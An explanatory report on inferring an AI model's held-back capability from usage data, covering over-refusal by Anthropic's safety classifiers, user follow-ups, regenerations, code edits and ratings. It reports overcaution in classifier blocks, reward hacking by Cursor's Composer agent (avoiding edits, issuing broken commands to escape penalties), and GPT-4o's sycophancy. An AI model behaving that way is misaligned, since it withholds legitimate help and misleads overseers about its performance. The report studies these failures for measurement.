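Anthropic has also used Clio to look for harmless requests that its safety classifiers had flagged. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. A cluster with many flags and a low rating probably contained harmless requests.

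Several such clusters turned up. Job seekers asked for help with their own résumés, and the classifiers may have mistaken these requests for attempts to track people because résumés are full of personal details. Programmers asked about security and networking. Dungeons & Dragons players listed their characters' armour, weapons and damage scores, and other people wanted advice on choosing a profile picture. A designer of safety tests might have thought of the security questions, but probably not the Dungeons & Dragons ones.

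The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. When the two disagreed, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's rating as correct. That is reasonable for résumés but less so for the security questions, where a second model could also misjudge the danger. The comparison also showed that the classifiers sometimes flagged too little. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

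A flag also doesn't always mean that the model refused. Some of Anthropic's classifiers block replies while others only alert staff, so a job seeker whose conversation was flagged may still have received good advice. To measure how much help the model held back, an analyst would need to check its replies in those clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that highlighting these errors was helping Anthropic's classifiers flag only real violations. They gave no before-and-after error rates, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

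### Fable 5: an able model behind a filter

It is usually hard to know whether a model could have done a task it refused. Fable 5 is an unusually clear case because Anthropic released the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with cybersecurity requests and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its outputs. In sessions where no classifier fired, Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

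The published rates of refusal and rerouting vary widely, depending on what was counted:

| What was tested | Classifiers on? | Refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, harmless test prompts, no system prompt | No | 0.01% of prompts |
| Fable 5, same test, with the Claude.ai system prompt | No | 0.59% of prompts |
| Fable 5.1, same test, no system prompt | No | 0% of prompts |
| Fable 5.1, same test, with the Claude.ai system prompt | No | 0.34% of prompts |
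| Fable 5, real sessions around launch | Yes | Under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks | Yes | About 8% of tasks |

The first four figures come from Anthropic's purpose-built test, which uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The test measures how often the model itself refuses and excludes the classifiers that did the rerouting. The 0.01% figure therefore could not show that biology students would soon lose access to the model for most of their questions. The standing instructions on Claude.ai also raised Fable 5's refusal rate to 0.59%.

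The real-traffic figure is not directly comparable with the test result because it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. If sessions averaged ten requests and the classifiers fired once in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of requests. Ordinary traffic also contains far fewer sensitive subjects than the test does. Anthropic did not publish what share of the launch triggers were wrong.

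The average hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that most of the rerouted tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests were science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester called seconds0 gave Fable 5 harmless academic questions and used Opus 4.8 as a control. The write-up warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, which is a good reason to date any refusal rate.

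Anthropic has retuned the classifiers several times. At the end of June it added one to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August it retrained the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in testing, mainly by letting through everyday health questions, schoolwork and some clinical tasks.

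That reduction gives a rough estimate of how many of the original biology reroutings were mistakes. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use biology. If nearly everything it newly allowed was harmless, then at least about 85% of the earlier reroutings were needless.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. But its rules classify much professional research as dual use, so blocking a legitimate drug developer doesn't count as a false positive.

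### Refusal as a policy

A provider has to treat a message in much the same way whoever sends it, unless it knows something about the sender. Anthropic uses this argument to defend its biology safeguards. Developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Someone with worse intentions could send the same request as a researcher doing such work, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise their work as ordinary research.

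Let *h* be the share of senders who mean harm, *H* the extra harm that each could do with the stronger model's answer, and *b* what each harmless sender loses by getting the weaker one. Blocking the message is the better policy if

*h* · *H* > (1 − *h*) · *b*

If one sender in a million is malicious, and the extra harm is ten million times a harmless sender's loss, the provider should block the message even though almost everyone it blocks is innocent. A reviewer reading those conversations one by one would call nearly every refusal needless. Rerouting strengthens the case for blocking, because a harmless sender loses less (*b* is smaller) with an answer from Opus than with a flat refusal. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers, and nobody would have had the stronger answers during that time.

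The weak point in this defence is *H*, which depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon technique, it found that several less capable models, including other companies' GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Blocking that behaviour therefore prevented little harm directly, yet it made routine coding worse for other users. Anthropic replies that a wide margin keeps attackers who get slightly past the classifiers away from the truly dangerous abilities. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* considers the company's caution understandable, given that Fable 5 without safeguards has the hacking abilities of Mythos. The margin may well be worthwhile, but we can't tell from usage logs, which record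 the harmless requests it blocks but not the attacks it deters.

The policy argument also weakens when a provider has a practical way to tell senders apart, and a refusal that was once justified may become needless. Anthropic now offers vetted biologists less restrictive access, and for Opus 5 and 5.5 it considers "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests.

### Requests that people stop making

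Logs probably understate the harm from refusals, because people who expect to be refused stop asking. Suppose users make 1,000 requests a week, 100 of them about biology, and the classifier blocks all 100. If biologists then take 60 of their requests elsewhere, the block rate falls from 10% to 4.3% (40 of 940), although the classifier has not improved. Some who remain may reword their questions until they get through, which lowers the rate further.

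Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, and it directs security professionals to Opus when Fable blocks their work. This advice may be sensible, but when users follow it, their requests are missing from Fable's usage data, which makes Fable's record look better.

Replaying requests that people sent to an older model, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity, partly avoids this problem because those users had not yet learned what Fable would block. Another approach is to measure how usage changes after a provider relaxes a classifier. If biology's share of requests rose in the weeks after the August change by more than it rose for Anthropic's other models, the difference would give some idea of how much demand the earlier blocks had suppressed. It would be an underestimate, since some people who left would never learn that the rules had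 changed.

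## What users write back after a poor answer

Often the only sign in a log that an answer disappointed someone is the next thing they typed. Most attempts to collect such messages use categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, who extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from people's chats with models. They distinguish four kinds of negative feedback from praise:

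| What the user does | Example | Does it give the model new information? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | Sometimes |
| Points out an error and corrects it | Telling ChatGPT that "Missouri" has two S's, not four | Yes |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "thats still wrong" | Only that something is wrong |
| Asks for clarification or missing detail | "Could you provide more details?" | Sometimes |
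| Praises the answer | "Thank you, that actually made sense!" | No |

The last column matters because an answer that improves after the user adds information is little evidence of held-back capability.

### How a model labels the messages

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied these categories to two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each full conversation, a description of each category, and four worked examples. The model labelled every user message after the first and could choose "no feedback". To check the labels, the researchers read 109 conversations themselves. When a message fitted two negative categories, they chose the more informative one, ranking corrections first and rephrasings last.

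GPT-4o-mini did badly on this test. It found 58% of the negative messages, but only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative. Judging from the published scores, about a quarter of all the messages were negative, so picking messages at random would have been nearly as accurate.

Human readers can't always tell when a user is disappointed, so a newer model may still miss some cases even though it should agree better with those readers. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% at identifying those messages from their text alone, on a measure where guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect detector scores 100%. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 33%.

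Showing GPT-5.1 the assistant's reply as well lowered its score to 19.9%. In one misclassified case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function and the user pasted in an unrelated line of code. The user was content and had moved on, but the change of subject looked like a complaint. Some methods did better by comparing each message with the user's previous one and looking for an unusual change. For example, one person asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". Even these methods scored no more than about 33%, which suggests that many disappointed users don't show it in what they write.

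### Scoring developers' tone

Another option is to measure tone instead of using the categories. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to an AI assistant over nine weeks. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for anger. The researchers fixed this with a second prompt that separated the developer's own words from the error text.

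The method could score about 83% of the messages. Each of the others was the first message in its conversation, so there was no earlier reply to judge. Most of the scores were uninformative, with 75% of all messages scored neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive. The 8% scored negative or positive is still about 13 times the share of messages for which developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

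Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand. Under their rules, they were to judge whether the developer seemed satisfied, not whether the assistant was right, and to look at the surrounding messages only if the message itself was unclear. Thanks, or a smooth move to the next step, counted as satisfaction. Complaints, corrections and new errors caused by the assistant's advice counted as dissatisfaction. So did an apology in the assistant's next reply, which is a risky rule because models sometimes apologise when they were right. They were to use the label "cannot judge" for error messages pasted without comment, abrupt changes of subject, and anything still unclear after about three minutes.

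Gemini's ratings matched the human labels in 75% of cases overall, and in 85% of cases for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. Errors among neutral messages matter most because neutral messages are so common. If a quarter of the messages rated neutral did express an opinion, they would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as the method found. A developer who pastes in the next error message without comment may also be as frustrated as one who swears at the assistant.

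### How often feedback occurs, and after what

Liu, Zhang and Choi found that feedback makes up more than half of what users write later in a conversation. They counted feedback in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat, 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and nearly every message from the fifth on. These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from a set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already selected and annotated for feedback, and the counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores, which imply that three quarters of messages contained no feedback.

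In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify a much larger sample, the messages in WildChat's longer conversations. About 45% of the follow-ups contained feedback or repeated the request, which falls between the earlier figures. They too found that such messages became more common as conversations went on, partly because people who got what they wanted early had no reason to continue.

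Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both datasets and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Follow-up messages are therefore a poor way to find over-refusal, at least in these datasets.

Vague requests explain some of the complaints. On a 0-to-1 scale based on qualities such as how specific and realistic a request is, LMSYS requests that led to complaints averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 for a random selection. In WildChat, where people were more often doing real tasks, both groups averaged about 0.32, so the typical complaint there did not follow an unusually poor request.

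Praise is also hard to interpret. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets, because users tended to thank the model for complying with requests it should have refused. An analyst who used praised answers as examples of the model's best work would include some of these.

### Training on complaints

If complaints exposed general weaknesses in a model's answers, then training on repaired answers should produce a better model. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old requests and training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. In one version GPT-4o-mini got only the original request. In another it also got the disappointing answer and the user's complaint. These are the scores for training on WildChat conversations:

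| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench has real requests that are about five times as long. Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaints improved Vicuna's results on MT-Bench but not Mistral's, and worsened both models' results on WildBench. The researchers suggest that the repaired answers may help only with easier tasks. Alternatively, since WildBench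 requests usually spell out what the user wants, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

Another of their results favours the second explanation. They had a scoring model compare the answers written using the complaint with those written from scratch. Given only the original WildChat request, it preferred the complaint-based answer 9% of the time. This rose to 44% when it was given the complaint as well. The complaints apparently gave GPT-4o-mini information that the requests lacked, so many of the original answers may have been reasonable responses to what the user had typed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also compares revisions based on users' feedback with revisions based on the conversation alone.

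Jin and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested how well replies suited a particular user. They trained a small Llama model on answers rewritten in light of users' follow-ups. A model judge simulating the user preferred its replies to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the rewriting had ignored the follow-ups. On AlpacaEval, a general test that isn't tailored to particular users, the two versions scored 35.2% and 34.7% respectively. The model seems to have learned more from the follow-ups about what these users liked than about how to answer well in general. The data also needed heavy filtering. Without it, the gain on the simulated-user test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, because the raw messages included harmful suggestions and feedback that contradicted the user's own earlier request.

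### Requests repeated with nothing added

In one of Jin and colleagues' categories, "re-attempt without feedback", the user asks for the same thing again and adds nothing, which largely avoids the problem of new information. This category covers 4.77% of the messages they classified, or about one follow-up in fifteen. If the second answer is better, the model already had the information it needed the first time, so its first answer probably fell short of what it could do.

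The category still needs cleaning before anyone uses it this way. The labelling prompt compares the user's two requests without the model's reply, so the label cannot reflect the reply's quality. In one published example, a user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for "20 more". That user may have been happy with the replies and wanted another batch. In the other, the user repeats a request for image prompts and inserts the word "Best", which gives no new information and sounds more like disappointment. An analyst should probably exclude requests for lists, jokes, pictures and anything else people like more of.

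Chance is a bigger problem. If users repeat a request only when the answer fails, every first answer in the sample will be a failure, and many second answers will be better by chance alone. A good second answer after a failed first one shows that the model could do the task, but not that it had been doing worse than its own average.

When a user repeats a request, the model also has its first answer in its context, and the repetition is a hint that the user didn't like it. The model might then take more care, or it might build on its earlier mistake, as the models in Laban and colleagues' experiment often did. A useful comparison would therefore include a third set of answers, generated afresh from the original request. If the second answers are better on average than these fresh ones, the hint probably made a difference, and the model could have taken the same care from the start.

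Users can also challenge an answer without repeating their request. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, looking for "friction", which they define as anything that slows a user's progress. When users responded by challenging the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of conversations. Rewording the request tended to work less well. A bare challenge contains no new facts, so an answer that improves after one is good evidence that the model could have done better the first time. But a model judged these outcomes, and a model that gives in to a mistaken user can also look cooperative.

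### Complaints that are not the model's fault

Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They attributed 38.6% of it to the model alone and 19.4% to the user alone, nearly always because the user's request left something out. In the remaining 42.0%, the user was vague and the model then guessed wrong. The user's wording therefore contributed to about 61% of the friction, though the model could have asked for clarification before answering.

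Shao and colleagues attribute 28.5% of friction to "capability limitations", the largest of the causes they assign to the model. This label is especially hard to trust because a transcript in which the model can't do something looks much like one in which it could have but didn't. They also adjusted each labelling question until Claude matched human labels on ten conversations, and a perfect match on those ten doesn't show how accurate the labels are on others.

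Users also change their minds. Someone may ask for a vegetarian menu and later ask which chicken dish to serve first. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that models rarely detect when a message conflicts with an earlier requirement and tend to follow the latest instruction. When asked to classify such messages, they often label them as normal conversation. A judge with this weakness could mark the first menu as a poor answer because it has no chicken, even though the user had asked for a vegetarian one.

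Sometimes the user is wrong. A student in the study described below told ChatGPT, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". Nobody can tell who was right without checking the coursework. A record of complaints most needs an independent check in cases like this, because a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a false one.

### Silence and giving up

A user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have left dissatisfied. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 check 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures, after excluding those that consisted of an immediate refusal. It labeled 63% as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the conversation simply stops.

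Those percentages depend heavily on the judge, which worked from lists of signals that models had extracted rather than from the conversations themselves. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both worked from such lists, but both could still be wrong. Also, 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign was lower, but still 50%.

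Potts and Sudhof also had more recent models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the requests. The new answers contained far fewer failures, and most of these were again invisible. Their invisibility means little, since these were single requests with no user there to react.

Some users say nothing after a poor answer because they don't realise that complaining could help. In interviews reported in *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users were especially likely to abandon a chatbot after a breakdown, and several had not known they could give it feedback. Complaint records will therefore overrepresent people who know how to get more out of a model.

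*Learning to Live with AI* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the link between frustration and giving up most clearly. It studied 36 American undergraduates who handed over their full ChatGPT histories, 10,536 messages in all. When ChatGPT made a mistake and then fixed it, students usually carried on. One pointed out that it had counted too many S's in "Missouri", received an apology and a new calculation, and stayed for the rest of the session. When the mistakes continued, messages went from "doesnt work" to "thats wrong" and occasionally to "never mind". Across all the histories, expressions of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop using ChatGPT, and apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that they would keep using it. The sample is small, and the histories end in January 2024, so these links may be stronger or weaker with current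 models.

Nam and colleagues looked for the same link among Google's developers. Those who wrote more negative messages in one four-week period were less likely to return in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15, so negative messages are a weak predictor of who will leave.

Persistent users can distort the record too. One student preparing for an R programming exam kept going for 141 turns while ChatGPT apologised more than 20 times without producing a correct answer. By the end the student had stopped asking for help and was feeding it deliberately altered code to see whether it would notice. Counting complaints by message, like sampling by reply, would give that one conversation more weight than dozens of students who each typed "never mind" and left.

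## Regenerate clicks, edits and ratings

Many people respond to a disappointing answer by regenerating it, editing the text themselves, or giving it a thumbs-down, without writing anything about it. A provider can count these actions without a model to interpret them, but people also do all three for reasons unrelated to held-back capability.

### Regenerating a reply

A regenerate button makes the model answer the same message again. The retry rate is the share of replies that users regenerated at least once. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tracked it on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. They trained a small model on the clicks to predict whether a user would regenerate a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the user seemed least likely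 to regenerate. After 30 days, this version had retained about 25% more of its new users than a version without the selection step.

The underlying chatbot was the same in both versions, so it could already write replies that kept more people coming back. That fits the definition of held-back capability, provided the company was willing to pay for four replies instead of one. The small model had to choose before the user reacted, so Chai could offer this service to users, unlike an analyst's choice of the best attempt in hindsight. But people return to an entertainment app for many reasons besides the quality of its replies. In another Chai test, for example, one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues reported only relative changes, not the retry rate itself, and their chatbot was primitive by current standards.

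Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), a guide from Amazon Web Services, explains that clicking regenerate gives the model exactly the same input as before, whereas typing "try again" adds a new message. If the second reply is better, the improvement therefore didn't come from new information from the user, but it may be due to chance.

The first reply may also have been fine, and the user may have wanted another version to compare it with. In *Bring back previous-version toggles after “Try again”*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ChamJohn5 asks for an easier way to switch between versions, which was useful for creative writing, editing and coding. Someone else may click to test whether the model gives the same answer twice, or because the reply froze halfway. Amazon's guide also recommends letting users stop a reply and regenerate it immediately. Users who do this may have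 judged the reply by its first sentence.

Timing and later behaviour can separate some of these cases. A user who clicks regenerate two seconds after a long reply appears is probably not judging its content, and a user who looks at five versions and returns to the first was probably happy with it. To use this evidence, the provider has to keep the replaced replies in its logs. Under the design in Amazon's guide, regenerating a reply also removes every later message from the conversation, and those messages might include the user's complaint.

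An invented example shows how much a click might reveal. Suppose 10% of replies fall short of what the model could do. Users regenerate 12% of those replies and 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, 1,000 fall short and get 120 clicks, while the other 9,000 get 270. So 120 of the 390 clicks, or 31%, follow a real shortfall. In general,

P(shortfall | click) = *p* · *a* / (*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*)

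where *p* is the share of replies that fall short, and *a* and *b* are the retry rates for replies that do and do not. A click raises the chance of a shortfall from 10% to 31%, which makes regenerated replies a much better place to look than a random sample. Still, more than two thirds of the clicks are false leads, and 880 of the 1,000 shortfalls get no click at all.

If users also regenerate another 10% of all replies for fun, the two retry rates become 22% and 13%, and a click raises the chance of a shortfall only to about 16%. The overall retry rate more than triples, from 3.9% to 13.9%, although the replies are no worse. An analyst should therefore calculate retry rates separately for each kind of task, since people ask for a second poem for fun far more often than for a second answer to a tax question.

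### Menus that ask what was wrong

Some products offer several kinds of retry. According to AI Design Patterns' *ChatGPT's output teardown*, updated in December 2025, ChatGPT's menu offered "Try again", "Add details", "More concise", "Search the web" and "Think longer". Choosing any of the last four suggests what the user thought was missing or, with "More concise", excessive. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a similar menu in the university's own chat tool, which passes the user's choice to the model. An answer may therefore improve after "Add details" partly because the user has revealed a preference.

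"Think longer" is the most useful option for finding held-back capability, because it gives the model more time without adding facts about the problem. Any retry can succeed by luck, so an analyst should compare "Think longer" with plain "Try again", which users also usually click after a disappointing answer. If users accept 60% of the longer-thinking answers and 45% of the plain retries, the extra thinking probably helped.

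Even then, people may choose "Think longer" for different kinds of questions. The provider could avoid this problem by giving extra thinking to a random half of the users who click "Try again", then checking which group stops retrying sooner. It would need to allow for the delay from extra thinking, which might itself make people give up.

### How much of the output people keep

Coding tools can record much more than chatbots because they can track what happens to a suggestion after the user gets it. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally designed its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximise this rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept and save little work. GitHub now also measures how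 many accepted characters remain in the code.

Acceptance depends on the developer as well as the model. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers' habits and projects differed between accepted and rejected suggestions. Accepted suggestions also tended to come from older versions of the editing software.

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing less. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trained its suggestion model on users' decisions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes those that earn high scores, or rewards, more common. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward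 for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent whenever *p* is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If developers gave it the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

This probably helped users, since wrong suggestions are distracting. But suggestions with a one-in-five chance of acceptance stay hidden, and developers would have accepted a fifth of them. The acceptance rate doesn't measure that loss because it only counts suggestions that developers saw. Cursor could measure it by showing developers a small random sample of the hidden suggestions and counting how many they accept.

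Survival, the share of the output that is still there later, is a stricter test than acceptance, and its result depends on when the analyst looks:

- **After fifteen minutes.** Developers had abandoned 31% of the suggestions they accepted, according to Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*.
- **When the developer commits the code,** meaning saves it to the project's permanent history. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached this point. Developers had deleted most of the rest.
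- **Over the life of a project.** Participants in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) eventually changed 74% of the generated code, after leaving it alone for about 15 days on average.

The three figures come from different tools and users, so they don't show a single decline. Late changes are also weaker evidence against the model, because a project's requirements can change in two weeks. The commit figure may not be stable. Liang and colleagues quote 44% from Baumann's project, but the project's latest release gives 59.4%. The difference could come from new users, better agents or a changed calculation.

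A high survival rate doesn't always mean good code. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code with sessions in which people and agents shared the work. Agents' code survived more often in the first group (65.0% against 55.9%), but the committed code had about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Some developers in that group were probably keeping code they hadn't checked.

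People seem to check prose even less. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed recordings of people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, and of programmers using AI assistance on short tasks. About 93% of the AI's characters remained in the finished prose, while only 14% of the accepted code suggestions remained intact. These measures aren't equivalent, since changing one line of a code suggestion is enough for it not to count as intact. Davalos and Zhang suggest that programmers find mistakes by running their code, whereas nothing forces a writer to reread a sentence. But the writers had chosen short suggestions and often paused before continuing, so they may have kept more of the AI's text because they chose well.

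The writers deleted 7.2% of the characters the AI wrote and 9.6% of their own. Without the second number, an analyst might mistake ordinary revision for dissatisfaction with the model.

### Repairs and personal touches

For drafted emails and documents, a common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 (identical) and 1. Edit distance is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg takes one edit, while replacing "Best wishes" with "Cheers" takes ten.

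What matters for held-back capability is whether the model could have made the change itself, using what it already had. Liang and colleagues studied 53,614 pairs of code snippets from before and after an edit, by 1,141 developers using 20 models. (An earlier collection, Overwatch, covered 12 developers at Microsoft.) They had a model judge sort the edits by purpose. They did not ask whether the coding model could have avoided each edit, but the categories suggest some answers:

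| Purpose of the edit | Share of edits | Examples | Could the model have got it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the code does | 56% | Adding a method, changing the logic | If the existing code showed what was wanted |
| Improve its quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error, adding comments | Usually |
| Customise it | 10% | Changing displayed text, renaming a variable | Often not |
| Remove it | 9% | Turning the code into an inactive comment | The edit alone doesn't show |

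The mix of purposes was much the same for all 20 models. If edits were mainly repairs, better models should need noticeably fewer of them. The similarity suggests that many edits reflect what developers want to do next, though such broad categories could hide real differences between models.

An analyst could test an edit by giving a model the original context and the unedited draft and asking what needs changing. If the model can predict the repair, the context and draft probably contained the information needed to make it. Liang and colleagues ran an easier version of this test, in which models saw the developer's first edit and had to predict the final code. Training small models on real edits helped them most with customising and quality improvements, and least with changes to what the code does. Those changes may depend more on plans that the developer never wrote down. The scoring measured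 similarity to the developer's final code, so a different but equally good solution would have scored badly.

Repetition also helps to distinguish repairs from preferences. Someone who changes "Best wishes" to "Cheers" in every email is expressing a personal preference, but if thousands of people delete the same apologetic opening, they are probably repairing a fault in the model's writing. A preference can become a shortfall too if the product has a memory, because by the twentieth email it has had enough information to write "Cheers" unprompted.

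Edits are worth this trouble because they are common. Liang and colleagues cite research by Nam and others on about a thousand Google developers. After accepting a change from an AI assistant, the developers edited the code themselves 62% of the time and wrote the assistant another request only 12% of the time. An analyst who read only the written complaints would miss most of these corrections.

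### A coding agent that learned to avoid edits

Training on users' reactions can itself cause a model to hold back. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on billions of tokens of real use and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In tests with users, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

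Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

This is one of the clearest cases of usage data revealing held-back capability. Composer had made such edits before, and the engineers could restore them by changing how they trained it. The survival rate alone would have been misleading, because a larger share of an agent's edits survive when it attempts only safe ones. The engineers found the problem by also counting how often Composer made an edit at all.

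Composer found another loophole in its training. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid command to a tool such as the command line, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures. An analyst who saw the same commands in a log might easily have mistaken them for a lack of skill.

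### What ratings reward

Ratings are rare. In the study by Nam and colleagues, Google developers rated only 0.6% of messages. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings it got were the maximum four stars, so a fairly disappointing reply can still get the top rating.

The best-known failure of ratings came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

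The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

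OpenAI listed changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible causes alongside ratings, and called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode does show that increasing favourable reactions is a different task from recovering lost capability. Suppose someone shares a business plan with a serious flaw. A model that could have found the flaw but praises the plan has held back, and it may get a thumbs-up for the praise. An analyst who examined only replies with a thumbs-down would then miss the case.

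A thumbs-down is still a good reason to examine a reply because, as OpenAI observes, it usually means something went wrong. A misleading rating wastes a reviewer's time in this case, but if developers use ratings as a reward, misleading ones change how the model responds to everyone.

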